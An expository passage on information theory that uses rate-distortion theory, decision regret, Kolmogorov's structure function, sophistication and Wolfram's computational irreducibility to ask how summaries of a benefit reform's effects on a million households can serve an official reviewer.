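The table gives the number of bits a summary of the household record needs under different standards, assuming each household independently has a one per cent risk of harm. The figures come from applying the theory to an invented plan.

| What the official requires | Bits |
|---|---|
| The exact record | 80,800 |
| No more than 0.5% of entries wrong, on average | 35,400 |
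| No more than 1% of entries wrong, on average | 0 |
| A list of 100,000 households that misses no harmed one | 33,900 |
| The exact number of harmed households | 20 |
| That number to within 10,000 | 6 |
| Whether the number exceeds a fixed threshold | 1 |

The first row is H(0.01), or 0.0808 bits, for each of a million households (the 81,000 used earlier is the same total, rounded). Subtracting H(0.005), which is 0.0454, gives the second row, and subtracting H(0.01) gives the third. For the fourth, no uncertainty remains about the 900,000 households that are not on the list. Each of the 100,000 on the list has a one in ten chance of being harmed, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per household, or 46,900 in all. The list therefore supplies 80,800 − 46,900 = 33,900 bits. The number of harmed households has 1,000,001 possible values, so 20 bits can give it exactly. Fifty different reports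 (10,000, 30,000, 50,000 and so on) are enough to give it to within 10,000, and 6 bits can distinguish 64 reports.

Assuming that the households are independent makes the exact record longest, because their joint entropy can never exceed the sum of their separate entropies.

### What an average error rate can hide

The zero in the third row is for the summary "nobody is harmed", which just meets the standard with an error rate of one per cent. This summary is the same for every plan, so it carries no information, and it leaves out every victim.

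A stricter standard still doesn't bring the victims back in proportion. At 0.5 per cent, with 35,400 bits, even the best summary names about 5,050 households, of which only about 25 are there by mistake, and leaves out about 4,975 others that are harmed. An official who counted the names would conclude that the plan does half as much harm as it does. When harm is rare and both kinds of mistake count equally, naming a doubtful household is usually more likely to add a mistake than to prevent one. Information theorists know the effect in general form. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the best approximations of a source like this one almost never match any record that the source is likely to produce, because they contain too few ones.

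A one-sided measure prevents this. Suppose that missing a harmed household carries an infinite penalty, and wrongly including an unharmed one carries a penalty of one. Any summary with a finite average penalty must then include every harmed household, and the bits go towards shortening the list. Listing all million households takes no bits but is useless. Cutting the list to 500,000 takes about 10,100 bits, to 100,000 takes 33,900, and to 20,000 takes 60,800. With the full 80,800 bits, the list contains only the 10,000 harmed households. For 33,900 bits, about as many as the 0.5 per cent standard requires, the official can get a list that misses nobody but includes 90,000 false alarms. Whether that is better than a summary meeting the 0.5 per cent standard depends on what the official will do with it. The long list is clearly better for sending out warning letters, but it might be ruinous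 for paying compensation.

### Average limits and guaranteed limits

The standards in the second and third rows are averages over all the records that the forecast allows. The summary "Nobody is harmed" has an average error rate of one per cent, but if the plan harms half the country, the summary's error rate is 50 per cent.

A guarantee for every possible record requires a far longer summary. One picture is accurate enough only for the records that differ from it in at most 10,000 entries, and there are about 2^80,800 of these among the 2^1,000,000 possible records. Covering every record takes at least 2^919,200 summaries, so guaranteeing a one per cent error rate takes at least 919,200 bits, while achieving that rate on average takes none. The difference comes entirely from records that the forecast treats as almost impossible, so a guarantee mainly protects against a bad forecast.

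Infinite distortions raise the same problem, and *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014), a post on a Princeton University blog, works out their effect on the rate. Suppose that any wrong entry counts as infinite distortion. If the official accepts a tiny chance of failure, the exact record takes H(p) bits per entry, or 80,800 in all. If there must be no chance of failure, the summary has to be able to express every possible record, and its length rises to one bit per household, or a million in all. In general, the rate is the larger of Shannon's R(D) and the rate needed to rule out infinite distortion for every record the source could produce.

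For the one-sided list, the second number is zero because the writer always has a safe answer. When the writer's book has no suitable list, which should be rare, the writer can send one reserve message, "treat every household as at risk", and no victim is missed. The post traces this device to textbooks of 1968 and 1981. Promising never to miss a victim therefore adds almost no bits, provided the writer may occasionally raise a general alarm, but promising never to make either kind of mistake takes more than twelve times as many bits as the near-certain version.

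The last three rows of the table are already guarantees, since they hold for any number from zero to a million. If the official trusts the forecast, the same reports take fewer bits. When the risks are independent, the total is almost always within a few hundred of 10,000, so reporting it exactly takes about 8.7 bits on average, and reporting it to within 10,000 takes none.

### Choosing the measure

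Shannon's theorem holds for any distortion measure, and according to Grünwald and Vitányi, the distortion function may be any nonnegative function that suits the situation. If two officials apply the theorem to the same record with different distortion functions, one may therefore need 80,800 bits and the other one bit, without either making a mistake.

The mathematics offers no way to choose between them, because the entries in the cost table are value judgements. Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth one missed victim, whether losing £50 a month is worse for a poor family than for a rich one, and whether it matters who is harmed or only how many. An agency that adopts the error rate because it is easy to calculate is still making these judgements, since it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, counts every household equally and ignores the size of each loss.

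Grünwald and Vitányi themselves doubt that a measure is easy to find, and they describe a measure of lost meaning as "elusive". They point out that someone compressing an image cares about that image, for which the average over all images may be irrelevant. The next view replaces averages with a curve for each record. Their other example is a measurement recorded to many digits, where the first few digits carry most of the meaning, but a measure that counts missing digits treats the last as equal to the first.

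### Decision regret

A reviewer usually reads a summary to decide something, so one natural measure of distortion is decision regret. This is the value of the best choice given the full record, minus the value of the choice the reviewer makes after reading the summary. It is zero whenever the summary leads to the best choice, even if the summary leaves out almost everything else.

Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, sets this out for a system that holds a detailed body of evidence and must act, check further or abstain. His main exact result is that a summary can merge two states of the evidence without loss if and only if they have the same best action. If the summary merges two states with different best actions, the reader sees the same message for both and must be wrong in one. If it merges only states with the same best action, the reader can always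 take that action. When each state has a single best action, the minimum number of bits for zero regret is the entropy of the best action. With three options, this is never more than log2(3), or 1.58 bits, however long the body of evidence is.

When some regret is acceptable, the smallest rate is again Shannon's function, with regret as the distortion and the recommended action as the reader's picture. The summary needs to contain only the recommended action, because replacing a longer summary with the action it leads to keeps the regret the same and, by the data processing inequality, never increases the information sent. Walsh says that none of this mathematics is new and that his contribution is to apply it to evidence. The paper contains no experiment.

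For the benefit change, suppose the official values the plan's advantages as much as helping 50,000 households, and counts each harmed household as a loss of one. Approval is then worth 50,000 minus the number harmed, and rejection is worth nothing. If every household has an independent one per cent risk, the number harmed will be close to 10,000, far below 50,000. Approval is the right choice for practically every record, so the record's 80,800 bits are irrelevant to the decision. In the forecast with a one per cent chance that the payment system fails and harms everyone, the best action differs between the two possible records. A reader with no summary would still approve, with an average regret of 1% of 950,000, or 9,500. One bit indicating whether the system will fail would remove that regret.

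A small example from Walsh shows how a summary can seem adequate and still mislead. Two bodies of evidence support the same conclusion with 90 per cent confidence, but one comes from a sound source and the other from a doubtful one. Acting is worth 0.50 if the source is sound and −0.10 if it is doubtful, while checking is worth 0.35 either way. A summary that gives only the conclusion and the confidence does not distinguish the two cases. If they are equally likely, a reader of that summary does best by always checking, for an average of 0.35. A reader who knew the source would average 0.425, so one extra bit about the source would be worth 0.075.

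Regret is also an incomplete measure of a summary. The previous section showed that a one-bit verdict is no evidence of the work behind it, yet the same verdict can be the ideal summary here because rate-distortion theory assumes that the writer is competent, honest and working with the reader's values. If the official lets the writer choose the values, the summary "approve" may have zero regret by the writer's measure and a great deal by the official's. Walsh also limits his result to a single decision. Information that does not affect today's choice may still help the reader to learn, or to judge later how far to trust the source.

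In the companion paper *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration* (2026), Walsh simulated a system that makes many decisions in a row and learns from the results. Controllers that adjusted the amount of detail to the situation scored higher in total than any controller with a fixed amount. The controller that always kept the most detail was the most accurate when it committed itself, but it scored lower overall, partly because the simulation penalized detail and partly because sorting experience into many narrow categories left few cases in each to learn from. The penalty is an assumption of the model, so the result supports the idea that detail can be excessive but doesn't show how often it is.

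### When the writer sees only evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the writer knows the record. In practice, the writer of a plan's summary has only a model, some test results and perhaps the experience of other countries, because the record does not exist yet. Information theorists call this the indirect or remote rate-distortion problem. Roland Dobrushin and Boris Tsybakov studied it in 1962 for signals that reach the encoder mixed with noise, and Hans Witsenhausen gave a general treatment in 1980.

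The solution turns the indirect problem into an ordinary one. Let x be the record, e the evidence and s the summary, which the writer composes from e alone. The original measure d(x, s) compares the summary with something the writer can't see. We replace it with its average over the records that are possible given the evidence:

d′(e, s) = the average of d(x, s) over records x, given e.

The smallest rate for the indirect problem is then Shannon's rate-distortion function for the evidence, with d′ as the distortion measure. The writer can summarise the evidence directly, without first guessing the record, because d′ already accounts for all the uncertainty about the record.

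Suppose the inspector from the section on entropy tests the payment system. Two plans in every hundred still trigger an alarm, half of the alarms are false, and no failure goes unnoticed. The official's values are the same as before. After an alarm, the average regret is half of 950,000, or 475,000, for approval and half of 50,000, or 25,000, for rejection. Without an alarm, it is zero for approval and 50,000 for rejection. These four averages are the values of d′.

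If the official receives no summary and always approves, the average regret is 2% of 475,000, or 9,500, as found above. If the summary includes the alarm, the official rejects those plans and the average regret falls to 2% of 25,000, or 500. The alarm takes one bit for a single plan, or about 0.14 bits per plan if the inspector reports on a long series together. The alarm is valuable when measured by regret, although its information content in Shannon's sense was negative.

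The remaining 500 is a floor. It comes from the one plan in a hundred that is sound but sets off an alarm, and only better tests can remove it, even if the writer attaches every test log to the summary. In the direct problem, distortion falls to zero as the summary grows. In the indirect problem, it falls only to the floor. An official who is unhappy with the result therefore has to find out whether the summary has too few bits or the tests give too little evidence, since a longer report fixes only the first problem.

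### A version for the memory of AI agents

AI agents that work for a long time face a similar problem, because they can't consult their whole history at each step and must rely on a compressed memory. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), from Fudan University, Meta AI and other institutions, treats this as a rate-distortion problem. Given a history h and a question q, the agent must choose an action. It sees the question, but it sees the history only through one of K memory slots, which amounts to a summary of log2(K) bits. The distortion is decision regret, which the paper mainly measures as the worst case over all histories, whereas Walsh uses the average.

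Its central theorem, called the exact forgetting boundary, states that a group of histories can share a slot with a loss of at most ε if and only if some single action is within ε of the best for every history in the group. How similar the histories look doesn't matter. So if no two histories in a set of more than K have such an action in common, K slots are too few, because two of them must share a slot and the agent will lose more than ε on one of them.

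Comparing histories two at a time isn't enough. Suppose a plan has three possible histories. Approval or delay is acceptable under the first, approval or rejection under the second, and delay or rejection under the third. Each pair shares an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable under all three. Walsh and the memory paper both warn against building summaries from pairwise comparisons.

The paper also proves that deciding whether K slots can keep the loss within ε is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. This is less of an obstacle for plan review, because one slot for each available action always gives zero loss and an official usually has only a few options. Working out which action is best for each record may still take a very long time.

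The researchers built DeMem, a memory system based on this principle. It splits a slot only when the data show that two situations sharing it need different actions. They tested it with two small OpenAI models on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about very long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, DeMem scored 0.911, against 0.888 for the best competing memory system, 0.681 for a model given the full conversation and 0.637 for ordinary retrieval of similar passages. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 0.920, against 0.906 for the same competitor. The standard deviations were about 0.04, larger than DeMem's lead over the best competitor, so that lead is weak evidence that DeMem is better. Its lead over ordinary retrieval is substantial. Language models graded the answers, and in a check of 150 cases they agreed with the majority of human graders 91.3 per cent of the time.

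Other measurements bear more directly on the theory. The researchers found only a weak correlation, 0.103, between how similar two pieces of a conversation look and whether they are compatible as evidence. With the same answering budget, retrieval by similarity recovered 66 per cent of the evidence the questions required, and DeMem recovered 83 per cent. They also ran an artificial test in which similar-looking situations often needed different actions. DeMem's advantage grew as the mismatch did, which was to be expected because they designed the test around it.

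All this evidence comes from answering questions on chat histories, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with officials and plans. The agent also sees the question before it chooses the slot, an advantage the writer of a report may lack. A later section covers summaries that must be written before the questions are known.

### Reviewers without a written measure

The main objection to this view is that real reviewers don't have a distortion measure. No official has a list of how bad each possible mistake would be, and officials notice many of the things they care about only when they see an example. In the grant reviews described earlier, the staff did not define the term on which each verdict depended. Without a distortion measure, R(D) is undefined, so a theory that depends entirely on it may seem not to apply to such cases.

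The usual reply is that anyone who approves or rejects plans on the basis of summaries has adopted a measure in practice. Two records that produce the same summary get the same decision, so the official is treating the difference between them as unimportant. One can even work backwards from a set of summaries to the costs that would justify them. Krishnamachari derives the form that every optimal scheme must take:

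p(y|x) = q(y) · 2^(−λ·d(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the reader gets picture y when the record is x, q(y) is how often y comes up overall, λ sets how strongly the scheme avoids distortion, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If we know how often each picture follows each record, we can solve for d.

Suppose an agency's summaries always name 10,000 households, and an audit finds that only half of them are harmed, so each summary omits 5,000 victims and wrongly includes 5,000 other households. Solving for d shows that these summaries are optimal for someone who thinks missing a victim is about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For the summaries described earlier, which name 5,050 households and miss almost as many, the same calculation gives a ratio of exactly one, as it should.

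The reply proves less than it seems to, because the calculation works for any set of summaries, including careless ones. An agency whose staff picked names by a poor method would also appear optimal under some measure, and the ratio of 6.7 might reflect a faulty database more than anybody's values. The implicit measure is the one the official's procedure follows in effect, and it should be written down because the official might well reject it on seeing it.

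Walsh's condition for merging suggests how to do this without asking anyone to fill in a table of costs. Someone shows the official two records that would produce the same summary and asks whether the decision should be the same for both. For example, the summary "10,000 households are harmed" fits both a record in which the victims are scattered across the country and one in which they all live in the same district. An official who would sign the first plan and refuse the second needs to know more than the total. If the country has 2,000 districts, naming the affected one takes another 11 bits.

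## The view that a summary can keep the pattern and drop the noise

An official who wanted to know which district would suffer had to ask, and the answer added 11 bits to the summary. On a third view, a good summary would have included the district's name from the start. Harm concentrated in one district is a pattern, and stating it can shorten the description of the full record by tens of thousands of bits. Most records contain both patterns like this and noise, such as which of two similar households happened to miss a payment. A summary that states all the patterns leaves out only noise, which has no short description. The same summary would then be right for every reader, because it depends only on the record, not on what each reader asks.

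### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov suggested describing a string x in two parts. The first part describes a finite set A that contains x, and the second gives x's position in a list of A's members. Describing the set takes K(A) bits, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole list and stops. Giving the position takes log2|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members. The total can never be much less than K(x), because the two parts together describe x. When K(A) + log2|A| is close to K(x), the set is a sufficient statistic for x.

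Suppose the benefits register lists households district by district, with 500 in each of 2,000 districts. The change harms 10,000 households, a random half of the 20,000 in 40 districts that follow no pattern. The shortest description of a typical record of who is harmed is about 20,280 bits, 280 to identify the districts and 20,000 to identify the households within them. The table compares four sets that contain the record, ignoring terms of a few dozen bits.

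| Set | Bits to describe the set | Bits to find the record in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit records | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Records with exactly 10,000 harmed households | 0 | 80,800 | 80,800 |
| Records with harm only in the 40 named districts | 280 | 20,000 | 20,280 |
| This record alone | 20,280 | 0 | 20,280 |

Using the second set wastes about 60,500 bits because it leaves out the districts. The last two sets are both sufficient, but the description of the set containing only the record includes all the accidents as well as the pattern. The set with the 40 districts has a shorter description, at 280 bits, so it is the better summary.

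Kolmogorov's structure function traces this trade-off. For each number k, it gives the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a description of at most k bits. If sets can be defined only by totals, districts and named households (a restriction that matters), the curve starts near 80,800 and falls to 20,000 at k = 280. After that, it falls by one for each extra bit. For example, adding the outcome of every household in one district lengthens the description by 500 bits and reduces the logarithm by 500. Thomas Cover, who reported one of Kolmogorov's talks, concluded that the set at the point where the sum of k and the logarithm first reaches its minimum describes all the structure of the string.

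The claim that such a set serves every reader assumes that the record is a typical member of it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, measure typicality by the randomness deficiency, log2|A| − K(x|A), which is how many bits shorter the shortest description of x given A is than its position in the list. If the deficiency is near zero, x has every simple property that nearly all members of A share. More exactly, if all but a fraction 2^−β of the members have a property that takes γ bits to describe given A, then any member without it has a deficiency of more than about β − γ.

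In the example, a given district escapes harm altogether in only one record in 2^500. Such a record would be several hundred bits away from typical. An official who knows the 40 districts, and knows that the record is typical, can therefore be sure that none of them escapes and that each has very roughly 250 victims, although neither fact is in the summary. The official cannot tell from the summary whether a particular household is among the victims, and answering each question of that sort takes about one more bit.

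### A curve for each record

Shannon's rate-distortion function describes a source, so a reader who wants to apply it needs to know how likely every record was. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define a version for a single record that uses no probabilities. The individual rate-distortion function of x is

r_x(δ) = min { K(y) : d(x,y) ≤ δ },

the length of the shortest program for any summary y whose distortion is at most δ.

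This is closely related to the structure function. A reader who receives y and knows the limit δ knows that the record lies within δ of y. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the set of all such records a distortion ball centred on y. An inexact summary thus names a set that contains the record. When the distortion is the share of wrong entries, a ball of n-bit records has about 2^(n·H(δ)) members, where H is again the entropy of a biased coin.

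Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove a counterpart to Shannon's result that the shortest message carries no more information than it has to. If a summary contains material unrelated to the record, there is another summary with a ball of practically the same size, and its length is only the amount of information the original summary contained about the record. In principle, an editor can remove all the padding without making the summary less accurate.

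The curve of summary length against ball size has to follow one rule. Halving a ball of 2^l members should lengthen the summary by at most about one bit, because a few smaller balls can cover the larger one with little overlap, and the writer only has to specify which of them contains the record. So as the balls shrink, the summary stays the same length or grows by at most one bit at each step. A theorem shows that for every curve that obeys this rule, there is a record whose own curve follows it to within an error that grows like √(n log n), where n is the length of the record in bits. For a million-bit record that is about 4,500 bits, times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Some curves have no exact match, because there are far more permitted curves than strings.

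### A plateau

One of their examples has a long flat stretch. The middle column below shows its figures for a million-bit record, and the right-hand column shows those for a typical record of fair coin tosses.

| Share of entries that may be wrong | Bits, plateau record | Bits, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 732,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One sixth | 82,000 | 350,000 |
| One quarter | 82,000 | 189,000 |
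| One third | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| Two fifths | 29,000 | 29,000 |

Accepting 333,000 wrong entries instead of 167,000 does not shorten the summary of the plateau record. One can picture the record as a pattern that takes 82,000 bits to state, with a sixth of its entries then flipped at random. The pattern cannot be approximated in fewer bits, so a partial description of it is hardly better than none.

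An official who sets the length of a summary without knowing the curve could easily make a poor choice. A summary of 70,000 bits gets about 35 per cent of the entries wrong, and adding 12,000 bits cuts this to 17 per cent. Adding another 82,000 only cuts it to 13 per cent. Shannon's curve for a source of independent entries can't have such a flat stretch followed by a sudden gain, because it is convex.

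The irregularity largely disappears on average. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that if records come from a computable source, the average of their individual curves is close to Shannon's curve for that source. One half of this result also requires the summaries in use to be roughly equally likely, which holds for independent entries and for many sources with stable statistics. Earlier work had shown that when the entries are independent draws, almost every record's own curve is close to Shannon's. The plateau record therefore shows a risk for records that don't come from such a source. The effects of a benefit rule on a million households are not independent draws, and how far their curves depart from Shannon's has to be measured, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

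### Why the simplest summary also fits best

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, among balls of a given size that contain the record, the record is at least as typical of the one with the shortest description as of any other, apart from logarithmic terms. A longer description therefore doesn't give a significantly better fit, where fit means how typical the record is of the ball. Shannon's theory has no counterpart to this theorem because it cannot express how well a summary fits one particular record.

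The argument is easier to follow for sets in general, where *Algorithmic statistics* gives a proof. A set can fit a record well even if its description includes needless detail. A record of a million coin tosses is a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings except one other patternless string. Describing this set takes a million bits because the description has to specify the missing string. The set of all million-bit strings fits equally well and takes almost no bits to describe.

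Suppose x belongs to a set A with 2^j members, and A's i-bit description contains k bits that have nothing to do with x. Then x must belong to at least about 2^k sets with descriptions and sizes like A's, since otherwise anyone who had x could identify A with a number shorter than k bits. All sets of this kind have at most about 2^(i+j) members between them, counting repeats, so at most about 2^(i+j−k) strings can belong to 2^k of them, and x is one of these strings. A program can list the strings in batches of about 2^j, and the batch containing x is a set of about the same size as A with a description of only i − k bits. The proof is harder for balls, because the replacement set has to be a ball too.

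The official can't compute a summary's randomness deficiency, but can compare rival summaries by adding the length of each description to the number of bits needed to locate the record in the set it describes. If one adviser explains the losses by district and another by rent level, the explanation with the smaller total is the better account of the record by this standard.

### Cleaning a noisy picture

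The theorem implies a method for removing noise. If random noise flips up to a share δ of the entries in a record y, the simplest record within δ of the noisy record is a good candidate for y, and with high probability the entries where it differs from the noisy record look like pure noise. De Rooij and Vitányi tried this in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* on a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white picture of a cross, after inverting 377 of its 4,096 pixels.

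Since no program can compute K, they replaced it with the length of a file after compression by their own program, which was similar to the common compressor bzip2. A search program then kept a pool of candidate pictures, altered and recombined them, and discarded a candidate only if another was at least as good on both compressed size and the number of pixels that differed from the noisy picture. For each remaining candidate, they added up its compressed size, the bits needed to state how many pixels differed, and the bits needed to pick the noisy picture out of all the pictures that differed from the candidate by that many pixels. The candidate with the smallest total was their estimate of the simplest sufficient statistic.

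The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. The chosen picture compressed to 260 bits and differed from the original cross in three pixels. A simple rule that inverted any pixel unlike most of its neighbours left 40 pixels wrong. The researchers used the original to check that the search had run for long enough, but not to choose the final picture.

The compressor was a poor substitute for K in one respect. It took 2,736 bits to encode the 377 random inversions, although a plain numbering of all such patterns needs only about 1,810. It still worked well enough here because a cross is a simple shape made of straight lines, which such compressors handle well. De Rooij and Vitányi chose their test objects with this in mind. The search was also slow, taking weeks on a desktop computer for an object with a compressed size of 20,000 bits, which was about the largest it could handle. The record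 of a million households, with 10,000 scattered victims, would be four times as large even with an ideal compressor.

### Who decides what counts as noise

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd defined effective complexity as the length of the shortest description of an object's regularities, which they expressed as a probability distribution instead of a set. Critics object that somebody has to decide which features are regularities. In the household example, one person may regard the 40 districts as the most important pattern in the record, and another may see them as an arbitrary list.

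Kolmogorov's approach seems to separate pattern from noise without anyone having to judge, since a feature counts as pattern if stating it shortens the whole description. According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020), the result is almost the same whether one looks for the shortest total description, the smallest set or the set of which the record is most typical, and whether the summaries are sets, probability distributions or programs.

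But if every set is allowed, the method can give an absurd answer. Consider the set of all strings that some program of at most 20,280 bits can print within a billion steps. The household record belongs to this set because its shortest description is about that long and quick to run. The set has at most about 2^20,280 members, and describing it takes only the two numbers and a fixed search procedure. Its total is therefore about 20,280 bits, which makes it a sufficient statistic, and apart from the fixed procedure it is simpler than the set with the 40 districts. Yet as a summary it contains nothing about benefits, districts or households. Because no rule picks out the 40 districts, the method treats the list of districts as an accident too.

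*Algorithmic statistics* contains a theorem that, for any string, some of the best descriptions carry the same information as Ω_i, the number of strings with complexity at most i. This number has nothing in particular to do with the string. The survey gives the example of restoring old recordings. Ideally, the simplest sufficient statistic of a scratched recording would be the music without the scratches, but two different recordings may yield the same information, which the survey says "looks like a failure."

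The best reply is to limit the sets that may serve as summaries. De Rooij and Vitányi did this with the cross by allowing only balls, whose centres are pictures that people can look at. The theorem that the simplest summary fits best holds for any family of sets that is easy to describe and whose sets each contain strings of a single length. In the household example, an agency could allow only sets defined by district, income, rent and family size, and the 40 districts would again be the pattern.

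The reply works, but it again depends on someone's judgment. Whoever chooses the family decides in advance which features can count as pattern, and when the family consists of balls, choosing it amounts to choosing a distortion measure. Still, this decision is smaller than the one the previous view required. For example, an agency that agrees to describe effects by district and income doesn't have to say how many false alarms are worth one missed victim.

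### Records with no good short summary

Some strings have no simple sufficient statistic. In an extreme case, a string is a million bits long and has a complexity of 100,000. A 99,000-bit summary of it can leave the reader with about 2^901,000 candidates, which is no better than copying out the first 99,000 bits, yet roughly a thousand more bits give the reader the whole string. Such strings are called antistochastic. Bédard credits Milovanov with showing that any 100,000 bits of such a string, plus a few bits of extra information, are enough to rebuild the rest.

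If the effects of plans were like this, no summary could keep the pattern and drop the noise, but there is good reason to think they aren't. A theorem in *Algorithmic statistics* limits the chance that a computer with access to random numbers will produce such a string. If a program of m bits simulates a plan's effects, including the effects of chance, the probability that the resulting record has no well-fitting set with a description of m + 100 bits is about 2^−100, multiplied by some fixed power of the record's length. Such a record would have to contain a great deal of information about which programs eventually stop, and computation almost never produces that, even with random numbers. The argument assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce the effects, which is a widely held view about physics but not a theorem.

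The bound is weak if m is large. The register of a million households may itself take millions of bits, and the bound then exceeds the length of the record. The bound becomes useful when the reader already has the register, so that m covers only the plan and the rules of behaviour.

Other records have no noise to drop. De Rooij and Vitányi also ran their program on a small greyscale picture of a mouse, without adding any noise. The only sufficient statistic it found was the picture itself, at 7,995 bits. Although every shorter version lost some structure, the quality suffered noticeably only after the program had discarded more than half of the information, and a version of 3,191 bits looked much like the original. When a record is all pattern, a summary can be shorter only by leaving out part of the pattern, and which part to leave out depends on the reader.

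### One household outside the pattern

The most serious difficulty for plan review is that an effect can be rare, patternless and very important. Suppose that, besides the losses in the 40 districts, one household elsewhere loses its home because of an error in the rules. Identifying that household takes log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. All these theorems leave out logarithmic terms of that size, so a summary can be optimal by the theory's standard whether or not it mentions the household.

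A summary in the form of a set offers some protection, because a sufficient statistic has to contain the record. The set "harm only in the 40 districts" does not contain this record, so the writer would have to change it to something like "harm in the 40 districts and in one household elsewhere". The official would then know that an exception exists, though not which household it is. A summary in the form of a cleaned record gives no such protection, because the household becomes one of the entries that the summary may get wrong, like the three pixels in the picture of the cross.

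In another experiment, De Rooij and Vitányi made 68 random changes to the characters of a passage from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and cleaned it with a compressor that had learned from the rest of the first two chapters. The cleaned passage had 46 errors. The program corrected 26 of the damaged places, left 20 as they were, changed 22 to something else wrong, and introduced 4 new errors. Some of the wrong changes produced good English. For example, "learned", which the damage had turned into "JeaFned", came out as "yearned". A reader would notice "JeaFned" and look it up, but could easily pass over "yearned". A plan summary that replaces an odd entry with a typical one creates the same risk, because it removes the sign that something was unusual.

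The best defence of the view is that exceptions take few bits to list. Naming one household takes 20 bits and naming a hundred takes about 1,470, so a writer can state the pattern and add a list of the worst cases without making the summary much longer. That is sensible advice, but compression can't identify the worst cases, so somebody has to choose them.

### Sophistication and depth

The length of the simplest sufficient statistic is called sophistication, a term from Moshe Koppel's work in the 1980s. A string of zeros and a string of coin tosses both have almost no sophistication. Both strings are also logically shallow, and the correspondence between sophistication and logical depth is exact.

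To compare depth with sophistication, one has to convert running times into lengths using the busy beaver function, B(d), which is the longest time that any program of at most d bits runs before stopping. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A running time is converted to the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long and then stops. Bédard reports a theorem, which other researchers had proved earlier, that a string's depth measured this way equals its sophistication, apart from logarithmic terms, provided that both allow the same number of bits above the minimum.

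One direction of the proof is short. Suppose x has a sufficient statistic A with an i-bit description. Because the description is only i bits long, a program can print A in at most B(i) steps, and it can then quickly look up x by its position in A. So x has a nearly shortest program that finishes in about B(i) steps, and the depth of x on the clock is at most about i.

The other direction uses a set much like the absurd one above. If the fastest nearly shortest program for x has ℓ bits and a clock reading of i, the set contains the outputs of all ℓ-bit programs with the same reading. It takes about i bits to describe and has at most about 2^(ℓ−i) members, because few programs run that long and still stop. Describing the set and then identifying x within it takes about ℓ bits in total, which is close to K(x), so the set is a sufficient statistic of about i bits.

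Nihat Ay, Markus Müller and Arleta Szkoła proved that a string must have astronomically large logical depth if its effective complexity is above a certain threshold. Below the threshold, its depth can be very small.

The theorem is too coarse to help an official whose record takes eleven days to compute. A program of about 50 bits, plus a fixed routine, can count to 10^15, so eleven days and one second are nearly equal on the busy beaver clock, and the theorem's logarithmic terms absorb both. Any record that a computer could produce during the official's career therefore has almost no sophistication in this sense.

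The proof shows where the slow computation happens. In a two-part description of a sophisticated string, looking up the string's position in the set is always fast, so all the slow computation is in working out the set, which is the pattern. A summary that states the pattern in the fewest possible bits therefore leaves the reader to do all of that computation. For the five-year effects of the benefit change, the shortest statement of the pattern may be the plan itself, with the rules of behaviour and the register. The table of district rents states the same pattern at greater length, but in a form the official can use.

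The reader's prior knowledge can widen this gap. Bédard shows that depth and sophistication no longer agree when both are measured relative to additional information. If a reader already has the first half of an antistochastic string with a million bits and a complexity of 600,000, the second half can be described in only 100,000 bits. Its sophistication is also 100,000, but its depth is still 600,000 on the busy beaver clock. The size of the gap depends on how much the reader's information reveals about which programs stop. A benefits register reveals almost nothing about that, so the two measures should still agree for ordinary readers.

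A writer who is short of time may not find the pattern. If a list of harmed households follows from a slow calculation, a fast compressor can't distinguish it from noise, so the writer may leave it out as accidental.

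## Whether effects that take long to compute can still be stated briefly and checked

Suppose the official wants to know only whether the benefit change will leave more than 50,000 households worse off after five years. The answer is one bit long, even though the model takes eleven days to run and a summary that let the official quickly rebuild the whole record might need tens of thousands of bits. The dispute is over how often a long computation has short answers that someone can find in advance, or at least check once a writer supplies them.

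### Wolfram's claim

The pessimistic side of the dispute owes most to the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Much of his evidence comes from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of its two neighbours. These three colours can combine in eight ways, and a rule fixes the next colour for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

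The results of some rules can be computed without simulating every step. Rule 22 makes a cell black when exactly one cell among itself and its two neighbors was black in the previous row. Simulating a million steps from a single black cell means updating about 10^12 cells, but *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the number of black cells in any row. For an even row, the number is 2 raised to the number of ones in the row number's binary form. The binary form of 1,000,000 has seven ones, so row 1,000,000 has 2^7 = 128 black cells.

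Rule 30 makes a cell black if its left neighbour was black, or if the cell itself, its right neighbour or both were black, but not if both conditions hold. The pattern looks so random that Wolfram's program Mathematica has used it to generate random numbers. Nobody has found a shortcut for computing it or proved that none exists.

Wolfram conjectured that most automata with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he wrote that predicting such a system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself", and he extends the claim to nature. His principle of computational equivalence holds that nearly every process that doesn't settle down or repeat itself is as computationally powerful as any computer, so no observer can predict its outcome in fewer steps. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he applies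 the principle to AI, which also has to compute its predictions.

For the essay, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour and had it continue new examples. The network got the simple regions right and the complicated regions only roughly right, and more training helped less and less. The network was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about what a large model could do.

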